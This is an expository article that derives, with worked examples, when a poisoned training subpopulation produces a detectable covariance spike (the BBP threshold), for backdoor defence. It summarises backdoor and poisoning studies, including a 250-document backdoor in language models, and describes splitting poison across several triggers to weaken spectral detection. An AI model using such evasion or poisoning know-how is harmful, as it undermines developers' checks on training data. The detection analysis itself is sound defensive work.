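# When a poisoned subpopulation shows in the covariance spectrum: the rank-one spike and its detectability threshold

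## What a poisoned subpopulation is and why to look for it in a covariance matrix

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker inserts or alters some of a machine-learning system's training examples so that the finished model does something the attacker wants. The developer trains on the whole dataset without knowing which examples are poisoned. These examples form a poisoned subpopulation, which differs systematically from the rest of the data because one attacker made it for one purpose. If that difference shifts the group's average, it adds variance to the dataset in one direction, which changes the covariance matrix (a table of how the measured quantities vary together). Whether the added variance is detectable in a finite dataset depends on the share of poisoned examples, their distance from the clean ones, the number of measurements per example and the number of examples. The Baik–Ben Arous–Péché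 (BBP) threshold, a result from random matrix theory, relates these four quantities.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Most of the poisoning discussed here plants a backdoor. A backdoored model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but behaves as the attacker chose when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a backdoor into a detector of US traffic signs. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit", and trained a standard network on the mixture. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without poison. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a careful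 tester might have noticed. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Such attacks often use false labels but don't need them. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, distinguishes "dirty-label" attacks like this one from "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger without changing the label.

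The poisoned share can be very small. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters using 250 documents per model, which was 0.00016% of the training text for the largest. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor from a small poisoned share of the pretraining data can survive later clean training, and that capability tests on clean inputs don't reveal it. Testing the model's ordinary behaviour is therefore a weak check, so a defender who has the training data has reason to examine it too.

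### Why the poisoned samples have a mean of their own

In the traffic-sign case, most of the training images labeled "speed limit" show speed-limit signs, and the rest show stop signs with a yellow square. Averaging each group separately, pixel by pixel, gives two different pictures. The vector from the clean group's average to the poisoned group's average is the mean shift, Δ, and its length ‖Δ‖ is the separation. The poisoned images differ in lighting, angle and background, but those differences mostly cancel in the average, while what the images share remains. They share the yellow square and the stop sign, and both contribute to Δ.

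This shift is hard to detect in raw pixels because photographs of the same kind of object already differ from one another far more than a sticker changes any of them. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) marked its small colour photographs, which were 32 × 32 pixels, with a 3 × 3 patch that covered 9 of the 1,024 pixels.

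A better place to look is the network's representation, the vector of numbers that a trained network computes for an input at a chosen layer. Training favours features that predict the label, and in a poisoned dataset the mark predicts its label almost perfectly, so training should amplify it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) made this argument in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* and found that poisoned and clean examples separated in the representation but not in the pixels. Gu and colleagues had already found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network that were active only when the mark was present.

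Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out the mechanism in a model small enough to solve exactly, in which a single neuron adds a quadratic term, (u·x)², to a linear classifier. Here u is the input direction to which the term responds. If u is frozen at a random direction in a high-dimensional space, it is nearly perpendicular to the trigger and contributes almost nothing to detecting it. If gradient descent trains u along with the rest of the model, u turns towards the trigger, and its overlap with the trigger reaches 0.6 to 0.95 of its maximum. We can't infer the size of the shift in a real network from one neuron on artificial data, but the result shows why training would enlarge it.

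Talk of "a shifted mean" suggests that the trigger moves every input's representation by roughly the same vector. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly in *Kill it with FIRE*. They took 100 images with and without the trigger and averaged the difference between the two representations at a given layer. They then subtracted that average from the representations of other triggered images and ran the rest of the network. At the best layer, this brought accuracy on triggered images back to within one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones in more than half of their combinations of attack, network and dataset. In the worst case, accuracy was 84.1% on triggered images and 97.5% on clean ones. Subtracting a single vector would be unlikely to work this well if the trigger moved each image's representation in a different direction.

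However, the best layer depended on the attack. WaNet, an attack that warps the whole image, was easy to undo at the third of the five layers tested but hard at the first two. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) likewise found no single layer that reliably separates poisoned from clean samples, particularly under attacks that relabel each class as the next one instead of relabeling all poisoned samples as one target class. Any claim that a dataset shows no poisoned group therefore applies only to a particular layer.

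### Variance along a direction

If each sample is a pair of numbers, we can plot it as a dot on a sheet of paper. The mean is the dots' centre of gravity. To measure their spread in a given direction, we draw a line through the mean in that direction, project every dot onto the line at a right angle, and compute the variance of the projected points, which is their average squared distance from the mean. The variance is the same in every direction for a round cloud of dots, but for a cigar-shaped cloud it is largest along the cigar and smallest across it.

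The entry in row i and column j of the covariance matrix Σ is the average, over the samples, of the product of the deviations from the mean in coordinates i and j. The variance along any unit vector u is uᵀΣu. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction v that the matrix only rescales, so that Σv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the axes of the data cloud, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. The largest eigenvalue is the largest variance in any direction. Data in p dimensions have p eigenvalues, which together make up the spectrum.

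Now put two round clouds on the sheet, each with variance 1 in every direction. One holds 90% of the dots. The other holds 10%, and its centre lies 5 units to the right. The mean of all the dots sits 0.5 units to the right of the large cloud's centre, which leaves the small cloud's centre 4.5 units away from it. The horizontal variance is therefore

1 + 0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 4.5² = 3.25,

and the vertical variance is still 1. Those are the two eigenvalues, and the eigenvector that belongs to 3.25 points straight from one cloud to the other.

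The poison in this picture also moves the overall mean by 0.5 units, but this is of little use to an analyst who has no clean copy of the data and so can't tell where the mean should have been. The analyst can recognize a lopsided spread without a clean copy, as long as the clean data would have been round. The top eigenvector then gives the direction of the shift, even if the analyst doesn't know the trigger. This is useful because a representation may have hundreds of dimensions, too many to spot the second cloud by eye as one can on paper. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) similarly explains that a feature shared by all poisoned samples creates a dominant outlier direction in the covariance of the representations.

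### The two-group model and the condition to derive

The calculation rests on a simple model. There are n samples, each a vector of p numbers. A share 1−ε of them is clean, with mean μ. The remaining share ε is poisoned, with mean μ + Δ. Sample i is then

xᵢ = μ + bᵢΔ + zᵢ,

where bᵢ is 1 for a poisoned sample and 0 for a clean one, and zᵢ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ² in every direction. The number of poisoned samples is k = εn.

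Seddik and Seddik describe poison in nearly the same way, as a cluster with a shifted mean and the same covariance as the clean clusters, and so do Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. Both papers let the noise vary more in some directions than in others, as it does in real representations. Assuming equal variance is less realistic but keeps the mathematics short. The poisoned fraction, written ε here, is π in Seddik and Seddik, φ in Flynn and colleagues, and θ in Granziol and Flynn (2025), *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*. Below, θ means something else.

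The fraction ε refers to the samples under analysis, which may be only part of the training set. For example, the image collection CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. In one of Tamang's experiments, the attacker marks 500 images from other classes and relabels them all as one target class. The poisoned images make up 1% of the whole training set (ε = 0.01), but about 9% of the 5,500 images with the target label (ε ≈ 0.09). This is a good reason to examine a labelled dataset one class at a time, though a language model's pretraining text usually has no such labels.

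In this model, when n and p are both large, the covariance matrix of the samples has an eigenvalue that stands apart from the noise if

ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/σ² > √(p/n).

The left side is the spike strength θ, which is the extra variance that the poisoned group causes along Δ, in units of the noise variance. For the two clouds above, it is 2.25. The right side is needed because even perfectly round data looks somewhat stretched in a finite sample. With few samples per dimension, some direction will show a high variance by chance, and a real stretch has to be strong enough to stand out from that. Two clouds with θ = 2.25 meet the condition with 1,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, where the right side is 1, but not with 1,000 samples in 6,000 dimensions, where it is about 2.45. To derive the condition, we first compute the extra variance from the mean shift for any ε and Δ, then find how strong it must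 be to stand out from the noise.

### Which question the threshold answers

Someone who suspects poisoning may want to know whether a poisoned group is present, which samples belong to it, or whether it changes the trained model. People often treat these as one question, but an answer to one can be badly wrong for another.

The BBP threshold applies only to detecting whether a poisoned subpopulation is present, and only when the test is to look for an eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix larger than noise alone would produce. Other tests have different limits. For example, an analyst with a trusted set of clean samples can compare means, and some tests use features of the data's shape that variance does not capture.

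Picking out the poisoned samples can fail even where their presence should be easy to detect. Tamang scored each CIFAR-10 image by projecting its representation, measured from the class mean, onto the top direction of variation and squaring the result. With 1% of the training set poisoned, a randomly chosen poisoned image outscored a randomly chosen clean one 93.4% of the time. With 10% poisoned, the figure was 54.5%, close to chance, although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered test images. The score probably fails at 10% because the class mean lies midway between the two groups. The attacker has moved 5,000 images into a class that already held 5,000, so ε is one half and both groups are the same distance from the mean. Squaring the projection then removes the sign that would distinguish them. Yet for a given separation between the groups, the spike is strongest when ε is one half,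 because that value maximizes ε(1−ε).

The effect on the model does not always increase with the poisoned group's visibility either. Flynn and colleagues trained an image classifier on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned. They varied the trigger's strength in the training images and kept the test-time trigger fixed. A stronger training trigger increases ‖Δ‖ in the input, which makes the poisoned group more visible. As the training trigger grew stronger, the attack's success rate rose to a peak and then fell.

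## Computing the spike that a shifted group adds to the covariance

The clean samples have mean μ and the poisoned samples have mean μ + Δ, so the overall mean lies on the line between these two means. The variance that the shift adds depends on how far each group's mean is from the overall mean.

### The decomposition, line by line

With a share 1−ε of clean samples and a share ε of poisoned ones, the overall mean is

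(1−ε)μ + ε(μ + Δ) = μ + εΔ.

The clean group's mean is ε‖Δ‖ from the overall mean, and the poisoned group's mean is (1−ε)‖Δ‖ from it on the opposite side.

In matrix form, the covariance is the average of ddᵀ over the samples, where d is a sample's deviation from the overall mean and ddᵀ is the table of products dᵢdⱼ. For a clean sample x, the deviation is d = (x−μ) − εΔ. Multiplying out gives

ddᵀ = (x−μ)(x−μ)ᵀ − ε(x−μ)Δᵀ − εΔ(x−μ)ᵀ + ε²ΔΔᵀ.

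Over the clean samples, (x−μ)(x−μ)ᵀ averages to Σ_clean, the clean group's covariance. The two cross terms between x−μ and Δ average to zero because x−μ does. The outer product of each clean sample's deviation from the overall mean therefore averages to Σ_clean + ε²ΔΔᵀ. For the poisoned samples, whose deviation is (x−μ−Δ) + (1−ε)Δ, the same steps give Σ_poison + (1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ.

Weighting each group by its share gives the total:

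Σ = (1−ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + [(1−ε)ε² + ε(1−ε)²]ΔΔᵀ.

The bracket equals ε(1−ε)[ε + (1−ε)], which is ε(1−ε), so

**Σ = (1−ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ.**

Tran and colleagues derive this identity in an appendix. Their Δ runs from the poisoned mean to the clean one, which makes no difference because ΔΔᵀ is the same for Δ and −Δ. They also misprint the overall mean as the poisoned group's mean in one intermediate line.

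The derivation does not require Gaussian data. It also holds exactly for sample means and covariances, if each covariance is computed by dividing by the number of samples in its own group. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), a survey of estimation methods that tolerate corrupted data, uses this finite-sample form. However, a measured mean shift contains sampling noise, which inflates ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² by γσ² on average when the noise is equal in all directions. With as many dimensions as samples, this inflation equals σ², so using sample group means in the formula can badly overstate the spike.

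### One direction gains variance

Multiplying the matrix ΔΔᵀ by any vector w gives (Δ·w)Δ, which is a multiple of Δ. All the outputs lie on one line, so the matrix has rank one. If w is perpendicular to Δ, the output is zero, so the shift adds no variance in that direction.

Suppose both groups have noise variance σ² in every direction. The total covariance is then σ²I + ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and the variance along a direction at angle φ to Δ is

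σ² + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²cos²φ.

This variance is largest at φ = 0, so the top eigenvalue is σ² + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖², with eigenvector Δ/‖Δ‖. The other p−1 eigenvalues are all σ². These are population values, for unlimited data; sampling noise will spread them out.

In a dataset with 5% poison (ε = 0.05) and a separation of four noise standard deviations (‖Δ‖ = 4σ), the overall mean lies 0.2σ from the clean group's mean and 3.8σ from the poisoned group's mean. In units of σ², the clean samples add 0.95 × 0.2² = 0.038 and the poisoned samples add 0.05 × 3.8² = 0.722. The spike is their sum, 0.76σ², and 95% of it comes from the poisoned samples. The top eigenvalue is 1.76σ².

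The same poison would be hard to spot by looking for samples unusually far from the mean. In 1,000 dimensions, a clean sample typically lies about 31.6σ from the clean mean, and a sample shifted by 4σ lies about 31.9σ from it. Clean samples' distances vary by about 0.7σ, which hides the difference. The survey notes that, in general, outliers that are impossible to identify individually can still be detectable together if they all lie in the same direction.

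A covariance of this form is called "spiked" in random matrix theory. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describe each sample in such a dataset as a random position along one axis plus noise in every dimension. That position follows a bell curve in the notes, but in the two-group model it takes only two values, one for clean samples and one for poisoned ones. The two distributions can have the same variance and so produce the same covariance matrix. Since the spike doesn't prove that the data contain two groups, an analyst has to look at how the samples are distributed along the top eigenvector.

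With unequal noise, the decomposition still holds, but Δ may no longer be the top eigenvector. If clean data have a variance of 3σ² in some direction perpendicular to Δ, that direction outranks Δ, which has a variance of 1.76σ² in the example. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), who proposed the backdoor defence *SPECTRE*, found that this often happens with poison in real representations. The proof by Tran and colleagues gives a bound for unequal noise. If neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction, the squared cosine of the angle between the top eigenvector and Δ is at least 1 − 1/θ, where θ = ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/σ² is the spike strength. The bound is 5/6 for θ = 6, which means close alignment, but it is negative for the example's θ of 0.76 and so guarantees nothing there.

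### What the factor ε(1−ε) means

In the two-group model, the 0-or-1 variable bᵢ marks the poisoned samples and has variance ε(1−ε). The spike equals this variance times the squared separation. The spike is zero if the samples are all clean or all poisoned, since there is then only one group, and for a given separation it is largest when the groups are equal in size.

| Poisoned fraction ε | ε(1−ε) | Spike at ‖Δ‖ = 4σ |
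|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.016σ² |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.16σ² |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.76σ² |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.44σ² |
| 25% | 0.1875 | 3σ² |
| 50% | 0.25 | 4σ² |

When poison is rare, the factor ε(1−ε) is close to ε because 1−ε is close to one. Using ε instead overstates the spike by about 1% at ε = 0.01, 11% at ε = 0.1, and 100% at ε = 0.5.

The factor is the same for ε and 1−ε, so a dataset with 95% poison has the same spike as one with 5%. Identifying the poisoned group requires other information, usually the assumption that poison is the minority. *Activation clustering*, a defence described in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), makes this assumption explicit. It splits the representations of a class into two clusters and flags a cluster as poisoned only if it holds less than a chosen share of the class, at most 30%.

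The spike can also be written in terms of the distance the poison moves the overall mean, δ = ε‖Δ‖, which gives δ²(1−ε)/ε. Moving the mean by 0.2σ with 5% poison requires a separation of 4σ and leaves a spike of 0.76σ². With 1% poison, the same shift requires 20σ and leaves a spike of 3.96σ². The survey uses this relation to show that corrupted samples cannot move the mean far without creating a direction of abnormally high variance. This strongly protects mean estimation but is a much weaker defense against backdoors, because a backdoor attacker doesn't need to move the mean by any particular amount.

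### Data that have not been centred

The derivation subtracts the overall mean from every sample, but some software skips this step. Honeine (2014) points out in *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* that the R function `princomp` works from the covariance matrix, while applying `svd` directly to a data matrix leaves the mean in. The uncentred second-moment matrix equals the covariance plus mmᵀ, where m is the overall mean.

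If the clean mean is zero, m is εΔ and the extra term is ε²ΔΔᵀ. Adding it to ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ gives εΔΔᵀ. Granziol and Flynn use zero-mean artificial data that they do not centre, so their rank-one term has no factor of 1−ε. In the example, the uncentred spike is 0.80σ² and the centred one is 0.76σ².

Real representations can have a mean far from zero. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added marked aeroplane images to the bird class. The overall mean of the representations had length 78.9, and the poison had moved it by 6.2. Without centring, the mean contributes about 6,200 (78.9²) along its own direction. If that run used 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, as in the paper's 10% setting, the spike from δ²(1−ε)/ε is only about 380. The top eigenvector of the uncentred matrix would then point mostly along the mean and reveal little about the poison. Honeine proved that the largest centred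 eigenvalue always lies between the two largest uncentred ones. If Δ is roughly perpendicular to the mean, the spike may appear as the second eigenvalue, and an analyst who inspects only the first would miss it.

### When the poisoned group is tighter or wider than the clean one

So far, both groups have had the same spread. If the poisoned group instead has variance s²σ² along Δ, the total variance in that direction is

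σ²[(1−ε) + εs²] + ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖².

If the shifted group has spread sσ instead of σ, the variance along Δ changes by εσ²(s²−1). A tight group can lower the variance by at most εσ², which is 0.05σ² in the example, but a wide group can raise it much more. With s = 3, the variance in the example rises by 0.40σ² to 2.16σ². An analyst who assumed equal spread would then infer a separation of about 4.9σ instead of 4σ.

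*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), which studies training spread across many participants' devices, gives the extreme case of a tight group. To show how some defences fail, the paper constructs an attack that puts all the poison at a single point, with zero covariance. If the clean noise has variance σ² in every direction, this also shrinks the variance in every direction perpendicular to Δ to (1−ε)σ². In the example, the variance is 1.71σ² along Δ and 0.95σ² elsewhere, a ratio of 1.80. The ratio is 1.76 when the poison has the same spread as the clean data, so concentrating the poison makes it stand out slightly more.

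Evidence about the spread of real poison is less direct. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found that poisoned samples have far fewer close neighbours than clean samples do in the representation learned by CLIP, a method that trains a model to match images with captions. The poisoned group could be wide, but a compact group with very few members would also have sparse neighbourhoods, since each sample's nearest neighbours would soon include distant clean samples. The finding therefore doesn't determine s, which an analyst would have to measure on known poisoned samples.

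### Several poisoned groups

An attacker can use several triggers, each with its own shift. Let group j make up a share εⱼ of the samples and have shift Δⱼ. The overall mean then moves by Δ̄ = ΣεⱼΔⱼ, and the differences between the group means add

ΣεⱼΔⱼΔⱼᵀ − Δ̄Δ̄ᵀ

to the average of the groups' own covariances. Every column of this matrix is a combination of the shifts, so its rank is at most the number of poisoned groups. It is lower if some shifts are combinations of others: two triggers that move samples in the same direction by different amounts still produce a single spike.

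The same limit appears in discriminant analysis, a method for finding directions that separate labelled groups. *Fisher and Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (2019) gives the maximum rank for c groups as c−1, where the clean data here count as one group. *On the Spectral Structure and Objective Equivalence of Orthogonal Multilabel Fisher Discriminants* (2026) explains that the maximum is one less than c because the groups' deviations from the overall mean, weighted by group size, sum to zero, so the last deviation follows from the others. This requires each sample to belong to exactly one group, so samples that carry two triggers should form a separate group.

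Splitting the poison can weaken the largest spike. If the example's 5% is split into two equal groups with perpendicular shifts, each of length 4σ, the single spike of 0.76σ² becomes two, of 0.40σ² and 0.38σ². The larger spike lies along the line between the two poisoned groups. If the angle between the shifts is 60°, the spikes are 0.57σ² and 0.20σ², because the part of the shift common to both groups still adds up in one direction.

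Hayase and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on CIFAR-10. They divided the poisoned training images into groups, changed a different pixel in each group, and applied all the changed pixels together at test time. With 500 poisoned images and a single pixel, the defence of Tran and colleagues removed 94% of the poison. With two pixels, it missed most of the poisoned images, and the attack still worked on 91% of triggered test images. These results fit the calculation, although the test measured whether a defence could pick out individual images, not whether a spike was present.

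### The share depends on which samples are in the matrix

Because ε is the poisoned share of the samples analysed, the factor ε(1−ε) depends on which samples are included. For the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images described earlier, it is 0.0099 in the whole dataset and 0.083 in the target class, more than eight times as large.

Published poison rates often use a different denominator. Tran et al. and Hayase et al. call 500 poisoned images "10%" because they divide by the 5,000 clean images with the target label. If r is defined this way, the share within the class is r/(1+r). The table shows what a quoted rate of 5% means under four conventions.

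| Source | Poisoned samples divided by | ε in the whole dataset | ε in the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | all samples | 5% | no classes |
| Flynn and colleagues | all samples, in two equal classes | 5% | 9.1% |
| Seddik and Seddik | samples in the source class, one of two equal classes | 2.5% | 4.8% |
| Hayase and colleagues | clean samples with the target label | 0.5% (CIFAR-10) | 4.8% |

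The mean shift also depends on which clean samples the poisoned ones are compared with. In Seddik and Seddik's model, the two clean classes have means μ and −μ, and the attacker takes samples from the class at μ, adds a trigger αv, and gives them the other class's label. This shifts the poisoned samples by αv from their original class, but they differ by 2μ + αv from the clean samples that share their new label. If v has length one and is perpendicular to μ, the squared separation within the target class is α² + 4‖μ‖². The separation is then at least 2‖μ‖ however faint the trigger is, because the mislabelled samples still resemble their original class.

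## Deriving the threshold a spike must cross to show in a sample

The spike strengths computed so far assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, whether a spike shows depends on how large an eigenvalue noise alone can produce and how large the spike's own eigenvalue is.

### Clean data have unequal sample eigenvalues

Suppose we take ten observations, each made up of ten independent measurements with variance 1. The population eigenvalues are all 1, but Johnstone's *High Dimensional Statistical Inference and Random Matrices* lists sample eigenvalues from 0.003 to 3.07 for a typical sample of this size, so the largest is about a thousand times the smallest.

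This happens because the largest sample eigenvalue is the highest sample variance in any direction, and searching over directions finds one where the sample variance is high by chance. For a direction chosen in advance, the sample variance of 4,000 samples of Gaussian noise is typically within about 2% of the true variance. But if those samples have 1,000 dimensions, the highest sample variance in any direction is about 2.25 times the true variance.

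We can estimate the size of this effect roughly. If we project n samples onto a fixed direction, the vector of projections has length about σ√n. Choosing the direction in p dimensions that maximizes this length adds about σ√p. The variance is the squared length divided by n, so the largest variance is about σ²(1+√(p/n))².

The Marchenko–Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967, gives the whole distribution of the eigenvalues. Let p and n grow together with the aspect ratio γ = p/n fixed, and measure variance in units of σ². A histogram of the sample eigenvalues of clean noise then settles to the curve

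f(x) = √((b−x)(x−a)) / (2πγx), for x between a = (1−√γ)² and b = (1+√γ)².

This block of eigenvalues is called the bulk, and its upper end, σ²(1+√γ)² in the original units, is called the bulk edge. If there are more dimensions than samples, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is zero, because n samples can vary in at most n directions. Unless the noise has very heavy tails, the largest eigenvalue converges to the bulk edge, though it fluctuates around that edge in a finite sample.

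| Aspect ratio γ | Samples, for 1,000 dimensions | Smallest noise eigenvalue | Bulk edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.81σ² | 1.21σ² |
| 0.25 | 4,000 | 0.25σ² | 2.25σ² |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 4σ² |

Noise can make the variance in some direction look 21% larger than it is when there are a hundred samples per dimension, and four times as large when there is only one.

*The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population* (2008) notes that a fixed number of spikes does not affect the overall distribution of eigenvalues, although it can drastically change the largest ones. A poisoned group adds one such spike, so the question is whether one eigenvalue lies beyond the known edge of the bulk.

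### The poisoned data as noise plus a rank-one matrix

In the two-group model, subtracting the sample mean from sample i leaves (bᵢ−ε)Δ plus noise, where bᵢ−ε is the centred poison label. Because bᵢ has variance ε(1−ε), the squares of the n centred labels add up to nε(1−ε).

Now write the samples as the columns of a p × n matrix and divide everything by σ. Let v = Δ/‖Δ‖ be the direction of the shift. Let u be the list of centred labels divided by its length, √(nε(1−ε)), so that u and v both have length one. The data matrix is then

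Y = G + √(nθ) v uᵀ,

where G holds noise of variance 1 and θ is the spike strength. The second term has rank one because each of its columns is a multiple of v. Centring also subtracts the average noise from every column of G. This costs one of the n dimensions in which the noise can vary, which makes no difference in a large sample.

The sample covariance, in noise units, is S = YYᵀ/n. Multiplying out gives

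S = S₀ + √θ(vwᵀ + wvᵀ) + θvvᵀ,

where S₀ = GGᵀ/n is the sample covariance of the noise and w = Gu/√n. The first and last terms correspond to the population formula, I + θvvᵀ. The middle term comes from sampling. The vector w is the difference between the average noise of the poisoned samples and that of the clean ones, multiplied by √(ε(1−ε)). Each of its p entries has variance 1/n, so its squared length is about γ. Collecting more data shrinks this term only if n grows faster than p. Because of it, and because S₀ is not the identity, the sample eigenvalue differs from the population value 1+θ.

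### The resolvent of clean noise

For any number z that is not an eigenvalue of S₀, the resolvent of S₀ is the matrix

Q₀(z) = (S₀ − zI)⁻¹.

(Here z is a number on the same scale as the eigenvalues, unrelated to the noise vectors zᵢ of the two-group model.) The resolvent has the same eigenvectors as S₀, but each eigenvalue λ of S₀ becomes 1/(λ−z), which becomes infinite as z approaches λ. A value of z where this happens is called a pole, so we can find the eigenvalues of a matrix by finding the poles of its resolvent.

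The Stieltjes transform m(z) is the average of 1/(λ−z) over all the eigenvalues of S₀, in the limit of large n and p. It satisfies a quadratic equation, which we can derive by considering one sample at a time. By definition, S₀Q₀ − zQ₀ = I. Averaging the diagonal entries on both sides gives

(average diagonal entry of S₀Q₀) − z·m(z) = 1.

Let gᵢ be column i of G. Since S₀ is the sum of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ/n, the average diagonal entry of S₀Q₀ is 1/p times the sum of the n numbers gᵢᵀQ₀gᵢ/n. If gᵢ were independent of Q₀, each of these numbers would be close to γm. But gᵢ is part of S₀, and the Sherman–Morrison formula, which gives the exact change in an inverse when we add a rank-one matrix, reduces each number to γm/(1+γm). Adding n of them and dividing by p gives m/(1+γm), so

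m/(1+γm) − zm = 1, or **γzm² + (z+γ−1)m + 1 = 0.**

This is the Marchenko–Pastur equation. Its discriminant, (z+γ−1)² − 4γz, factorizes as (z−a)(z−b), with the same a and b as in the Marchenko–Pastur law. It is negative between a and b, where the noise eigenvalues lie, so the equation has no real solution there. Above b it has two, and m(z) is the one that approaches zero like −1/z as z grows:

m(z) = [−(z+γ−1) + √((z−a)(z−b))] / (2γz).

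### Finding the spike's eigenvalue

The poisoned matrix S has a resolvent too, Q₁(z) = (S − zI)⁻¹. Granziol and Flynn proved that for Gaussian noise and large n and p it behaves like the fixed matrix

m(z)I − m(z)[1 − 1/(1 + θ(1+z·m(z)))]vvᵀ.

The paper writes θ as τ². The lemma's statement swaps the names u and v, but the proof uses them correctly. The paper's labels are not centred, which doesn't matter here because the lemma holds for any unit vector u.

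The proof uses the Woodbury formula, which extends the Sherman–Morrison formula to any low-rank update. It writes Q₁ in terms of Q₀ and the inverse of a 3 × 3 matrix, whose entries converge to fixed values as the dataset grows. The product vᵀQ₀v tends to m(z), and wᵀQ₀w tends to γ(1+z·m(z)). The mixed product vᵀQ₀w tends to zero because it changes sign when all the noise changes sign.

In directions perpendicular to v, the poisoned resolvent behaves like that of clean noise. Along v, it is

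vᵀQ₁v = m(z) / (1 + θ(1+z·m(z))).

Granziol and Flynn mainly need this expression at negative z, where a covariance matrix has no eigenvalues, to analyse regression on poisoned data. To find the spike's eigenvalue, we look for a pole above the bulk edge. Since m(z) is finite there, a pole can occur only where the denominator is zero:

1 + θ(1+z·m(z)) = 0.

This gives z·m(z) = −(1+θ)/θ. To solve for z, multiply the Marchenko–Pastur equation by z and write s for z·m(z):

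γs² + (γ−1)s + z(s+1) = 0.

With s = −(1+θ)/θ, the factor s+1 is −1/θ. Moving the last term to the other side gives

z/θ = s(γ(s+1) − 1) = ((1+θ)/θ)(1 + γ/θ),

and therefore

**z = (1+θ)(1+γ/θ).**

In the original units, the outlier eigenvalue lies at σ²(1+θ)(1+γ/θ). Here σ²(1+θ) is the population variance along Δ, and the factor (1+γ/θ) is inflation from sampling noise. The inflation occurs because the top eigenvector can tilt away from Δ toward directions with extra variance by chance. It is large when there are few samples per dimension or the spike is weak.

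### Why a weak spike leaves no outlier

The formula gives a value of z for every θ, but the pole it describes doesn't always exist. To see when it does, note that 1 + z/(λ−z) = λ/(λ−z). The quantity −(1+z·m(z)) is therefore the average of λ/(z−λ) over the noise eigenvalues, and the pole condition becomes

average of λ/(z−λ) = 1/θ.

Beyond the edge every term is positive and shrinks as z moves away from the bulk, so the average falls steadily towards zero. It is largest at the edge, where the square root in the formula for m(z) vanishes and z·m(z) = −(1+√γ)/√γ. Hence 1+z·m(z) = −1/√γ at the edge, and the average there is 1/√γ. The condition has a solution beyond the edge only if 1/θ is smaller than that, which means

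**θ > √γ.**

This is the BBP threshold. Written out, it is the condition ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖²/σ² > √(p/n) from the two-group model.

A weak spike has a large 1/θ, so its pole would have to lie very close to the noise eigenvalues to make the average large enough. But the density of noise eigenvalues falls to zero like the square root of the distance to the edge, which keeps the average finite. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors of Finite, Low Rank Perturbations*, derived the same pole condition for a much wider class of noise matrices and showed that if the density falls like the distance to the power α, there is a positive threshold exactly when α is positive. If the density did not fall to zero, even the weakest spike would eventually produce an outlier. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (2026) also ties the usual form of the transition to the square-root decay,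 and analyses matrices where the transition is discontinuous.

With γ = 0.25, the bulk edge is 2.25 and the threshold is 0.5. A spike of θ = 1 requires the average to equal 1, which happens at z = 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, where the outlier appears. A spike of θ = 0.4 requires the average to equal 2.5, but the average can be at most 1/√0.25 = 2. There is therefore no outlier, and the largest eigenvalue of the poisoned data converges to 2.25, as it would for clean data.

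A spike of θ = 0.4 is below the threshold, but the outlier formula still gives 1.4 × 1.625 = 2.275, which is slightly above the edge and so looks like a valid prediction. This value comes from the root of the Marchenko–Pastur equation that is not the Stieltjes transform. The formula gives the same value for θ and γ/θ, so 2.275 is the outlier for a spike of 0.625.

The dataset with 5% poison and a separation of 4σ has θ = 0.76. At γ = 0.25 its outlier is at 2.34, slightly above the edge, and at γ = 1 it has no outlier. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives (θ²−γ)/(θ²+γθ) as the large-sample limit of the squared cosine of the angle between the top eigenvector and Δ. This limit rises from zero at θ = √γ, so just above the threshold the top eigenvector is still nearly orthogonal to Δ.

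### Three critical values that are easy to confuse

The threshold can be stated for the variance the poison adds, the population eigenvalue, or the sample eigenvalue, and its value is different for each.

| Quantity, in units of σ² | Critical value | At γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance added by the poison, θ | √γ | 0.5 |
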